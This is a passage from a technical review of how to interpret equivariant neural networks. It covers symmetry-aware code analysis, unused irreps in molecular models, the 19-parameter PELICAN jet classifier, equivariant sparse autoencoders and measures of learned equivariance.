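This is of limited help to interpreters, because it mostly rules out networks that nobody would want. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that if an exactly rotation-equivariant network applies a function such as ReLU to each number separately, it can only be invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the input rotates. Such a network could not outline an object or predict the direction of a force. Engineers therefore use other nonlinearities, such as tensor products, which multiply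 irreps. For instance, multiplying two ordinary vectors gives a dot product, which rotation doesn't change, and a cross product, which is another vector. So the irreps in these networks do mix, according to fixed rules that physicists first worked out for angular momentum.

### One object, many codes

Researchers often study a network by plotting its hidden activations, or codes, and looking for inputs whose codes lie close together. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, explain why such plots can mislead when the network is equivariant. Rotating an object changes its code, so where it appears in the plot depends partly on the orientation in which it happened to be recorded.

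Distances between codes and averages of codes can be misleading, because an object's code shifts with its position. On the ring, the codes (4, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 4, 1, 0) belong to the same object, shifted by one place, but they are 4.47 apart. The code (3, 1, 0, 1) belongs to a different object and is only 1 away from the first. The average of (4, 1, 0, 1) and its shift by two places, (0, 1, 4, 1), is (2, 1, 2, 1), which is not a code for that object in any position.

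A better distance compares two codes after transforming one of them to match the other as closely as possible:

d(z₁, z₂) = min over g of ‖z₁ − g z₂‖.

This distance is zero for the two shifted codes. But the space it defines is often curved or has corners, so standard tools such as principal component analysis do not work on it. Hansen and colleagues instead apply an invariant function to the codes before analysing them.

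If the group consists of all reorderings and the code has one number per item, sorting the numbers works perfectly. The codes (5, 1, 3) and (2, 5, 1) are 5.39 apart. After sorting they become (1, 3, 5) and (1, 2, 5), which are 1 apart, and no other reordering brings them closer. For groups without such a shortcut, Hansen and colleagues use random invariant linear projections, which lose information. On the ring, for example, the projections depend only on the sum of a code, so they are the same for (4, 1, 0, 1) and (3, 2, −1, 2). A layer with many channels provides many sums, which reduces the loss.

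Hansen and colleagues tested sorting on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. This autoencoder was equivariant to renumbering the atoms of a molecule. They tested random projections on a classifier for rotated handwritten digits. In both cases, analyzing the invariant codes gave better results than analyzing the raw ones, and plots of the digits' invariant codes showed groupings that weren't visible with the raw codes. An ordinary network trained on augmented data had a similar problem, so building in equivariance doesn't cause the ambiguity. With built-in equivariance, the engineer also knows exactly how the codes transform and can correct for it.

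### Irreps that training leaves unused

An equivariant network for molecules can use symmetry to divide its hidden numbers into compartments, one for each type of irrep. Order 0 holds numbers that don't change under rotation, order 1 holds vectors, and higher orders hold patterns with finer angular detail. Training determines what goes into each compartment. In *Deconstructing equivariant representations in molecular systems*, Lee, Galkin and Miret (2024) trained a simple network of this kind to predict the energy of small molecules and examined each compartment.

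When they plotted the codes in two dimensions, order 0 showed clear structure related to the molecules' complexity, while orders 1, 2 and 3 looked like noise. They concluded that the network had largely ignored these three orders, and then trained networks without orders 1 and 2. The table compares networks after 100 passes through the data.

| Orders | Parameters (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
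| 0, 1, 2 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The network without orders 1 and 2 was by far the most accurate. Energy doesn't change when a molecule rotates, so a network can plausibly predict it without vectors, but it is less clear why leaving them out should help so much.

The retraining shows that orders 1 and 2 are unnecessary for this task, but not that the original network ignored them, since Lee and colleagues did not remove them from a trained network and measure the effect. The plots are also weak evidence because, as Hansen and colleagues explain, codes of order 1 and above rotate with the molecule, so they can look shapeless even when they carry information. Orientation cannot fully explain the shapeless plots, though, because some of the higher orders did show structure. Plotting the length of each vector, which does not change under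 rotation, would have been a fairer test.

### A jet classifier with 19 parameters

The most complete description of a trained equivariant network is in *19 Parameters Is All You Need*, where Bogatskiy, Hoffman and Offermann (2023) reduced a network called PELICAN until they could write it out as a formula. PELICAN is used to identify which jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, came from a top quark. The answer does not depend on the order in which the particles are listed or on the observer's motion, and PELICAN has both symmetries built in.

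The network starts from the dot product of every pair of particles' momenta, a quantity on which all observers agree. Apart from fixed scaling factors, the jet's score is

w = b + Σₕ [ cₕ · Σᵢⱼ ReLU(sₕ(i, j)) + c′ₕ · Σᵢ ReLU(sₕ(i, i)) ],

where h runs over two hidden channels and i and j run over the particles. Each sₕ(i, j) is a weighted sum of the pair's dot product, each particle's dot product with the momentum of the whole jet, the jet's squared mass and a constant, with a few extra terms when i and j are the same particle. In words, each channel sets a condition on pairs of particles and adds up how far the pairs that meet it exceed the threshold. The network labels the jet a top quark if w is positive.

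The network's symmetry, which treats all pairs alike, and its deliberately small size fix the form of this rule before training, so training sets only the 19 numbers. These two constraints make the rule simple, and sparsity in frequency plays no part.

The formula, which has 19 parameters, classifies 91.8% of jets correctly, compared with 92.9% for TopoDNN, a fully connected network with 59,000 parameters. It gives a random top jet a higher score than a random background jet 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% for TopoDNN. Symmetry alone doesn't explain the formula's performance, because LorentzNet, which also treats all observers alike, reached only 90.7% accuracy with 120 parameters.

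The formula is the network itself, so it describes the network exactly, but that doesn't mean anyone understands it. A jet can have 80 particles, which makes 6,400 ordered pairs, so a person can apply the rule with a computer but cannot follow it in their head. Bogatskiy and colleagues hope to link the numbers in the formula to physical quantities such as the mass of the top quark. Their evidence so far is that training from different random starts gives similar numbers, which at least suggests that the numbers reflect the data and not the starting point. They leave the physical meaning to future work.

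A larger version of PELICAN shows why such a check matters. In *Explainable Equivariant Neural Networks for Particle Physics* (2023), the network is trained to reconstruct the momentum of a W boson, which decays into some of the particles in the jet. Symmetry allows the network to give each particle i a weight cᵢ and output the sum of the cᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the particle's momentum. A natural reading is that the weights sort the particles, with 1 for those that came from the W boson and 0 for the rest.

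But the correct output does not determine the weights. Momentum in this setting has four components, so with five or more particles, infinitely many sets of weights give the same weighted sum. For a two-dimensional example, if three particles have momenta (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weights 1, 1, 0 and the weights 0, 0, 1 both give (1, 1). The first set implies that the W boson decayed into the first two particles, and the second implies that it was the third particle. A network could therefore be perfectly accurate while its weights pick out the wrong particles. The paper acknowledges this, compares the trained weights with the sorting interpretation and attributes the deviations to imperfections of the detector.

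### Sparse autoencoders on symmetric data

PELICAN's formula is readable because the network is tiny. For larger networks, a popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer as

activations = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …,

where the Dᵢ are directions from a long learned list and only a few of the strengths zᵢ are nonzero for any input. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable feature. This is a different kind of sparsity from the Fourier kind, because the autoencoder learns its directions from the data instead of taking them from the group.

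Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that standard sparse autoencoders work poorly on symmetric data. If a network's activations change when an image rotates, the autoencoder needs four directions to represent a triangle in four orientations. An autoencoder with too few directions learns compromises that match none of the true features, while one with many more can split a single feature into unrelated pieces.

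Their version separates what is in the picture from how it is turned:

1. The encoder learns to give every transformed copy of a picture the same strengths.
2. The decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activations for one standard orientation.
3. A separately trained matrix M converts these into the activations for a quarter turn. Applying M twice gives a half turn, and a second matrix handles flips.

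The third step assumes that rotating a picture changes the activations linearly, which turned out to be a good approximation. For a small convolutional network trained on pictures of simple shapes, the learned matrix explained 99% of the variance in the activations of rotated pictures, compared with 18% when assuming that the activations don't change. For DinoBloom, a large network for images of blood cells, the figures were 88% and 78%.

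Erdogan and Lucic compared the autoencoders by training probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the picture from the autoencoder's output. The table gives the probes' F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the pictures of shapes. Each autoencoder could use eight directions per picture, and the standard one had four times as many to choose from.

| What the probe predicts | Rotations: standard | Rotations: equivariant | Rotations and flips: standard | Rotations and flips: equivariant |
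|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Shape and position | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The new version usually did better, especially when the probe had to predict orientation. The comparison is not quite even, though, because rebuilding the activations of a turned picture requires knowing how far it was turned, and the standard autoencoder never receives this information. Rotations and flips also produce eight copies of each picture, so a list four times as long is still too short to give each copy its own direction.

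Tests on galaxies and blood cells avoid the first problem, because the labels do not depend on orientation and the probes used only the strengths zᵢ. Probes trained on the equivariant autoencoders were again the most accurate, and on the galaxies they matched probes trained directly on the network's activations. Yet the equivariant autoencoders generally reconstructed the activations less accurately than the standard version. In an artificial test where Erdogan and Lucic knew the true features, the equivariant version also reconstructed worse but found the features more reliably when there were many. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Accurate probes don't prove that it has, either, since the network may not use the information they detect.

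The networks in these experiments were ordinary fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, none of which was built to be equivariant to rotations or flips. Only the autoencoders had that symmetry, so the results are about interpreting networks trained on symmetric data. They do suggest that an equivariant network could be easier to study because, as Erdogan and Lucic point out, its architecture already determines how its activations transform. Nobody would have to learn M or account for the variance it fails to explain.

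### Equivariant and unconstrained networks side by side

The closest work to a direct comparison is *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025), which compares VoxMol, a molecule generator with no built-in rotation symmetry, with an equivariant model. VoxMol learned to reconstruct rotated molecules correctly, but its codes for the same molecule differed substantially between orientations, while the equivariant model's codes were identical. The paper concludes that VoxMol stores redundant versions of each molecule and suggests that this could make a molecule's properties harder to predict from the codes.

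*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) reports the average similarity between VoxMol's codes, on a scale where 1 means that the codes point in the same direction. It was 0.64 for two rotations of one molecule and 0.58 for two different molecules, so by this measure the codes were only slightly more alike when the molecule was the same. By contrast, the codes of Proteína, another unconstrained network, which generates protein structures, were approximately equivariant.

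Codes with a low similarity score may still be orderly, because they may transform by a rule that nobody has tried. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the example of a filter that measures differences in brightness between left and right. When the image is given a half turn, the filter's output also turns, but every sign flips. A measure that checks only whether the output turns gives a large error, even though the output changes in a regular way.

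Schlesinger and colleagues propose a measure of equivariance that does not require knowing the rule by which a network's codes change when its input is rotated. It compares the similarities between the codes of different inputs with the similarities between the codes of the same inputs after rotation. If rotating the input only rotates or reflects the space of codes, the two sets of similarities match exactly and the score is 1. In networks that were equivariant by design, this measure detected the symmetry, while an older measure that assumes a rule for the codes missed it. Data augmentation usually raised the score in ordinary networks. A score of 1 does not prove equivariance, and an equivariant network can score low if its rule stretches the codes.

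These studies measure whether codes behave consistently, which an equivariant architecture guarantees before any training, and not whether people understand the network better. No published experiment appears to have trained an equivariant and an unconstrained network to the same accuracy on the same task and then compared how well people can state their rules, predict their outputs or anticipate the effect of removing a part. The permutation networks would be good candidates for this experiment because Wu and colleagues' proofs already quantify how much of a network an explanation covers.
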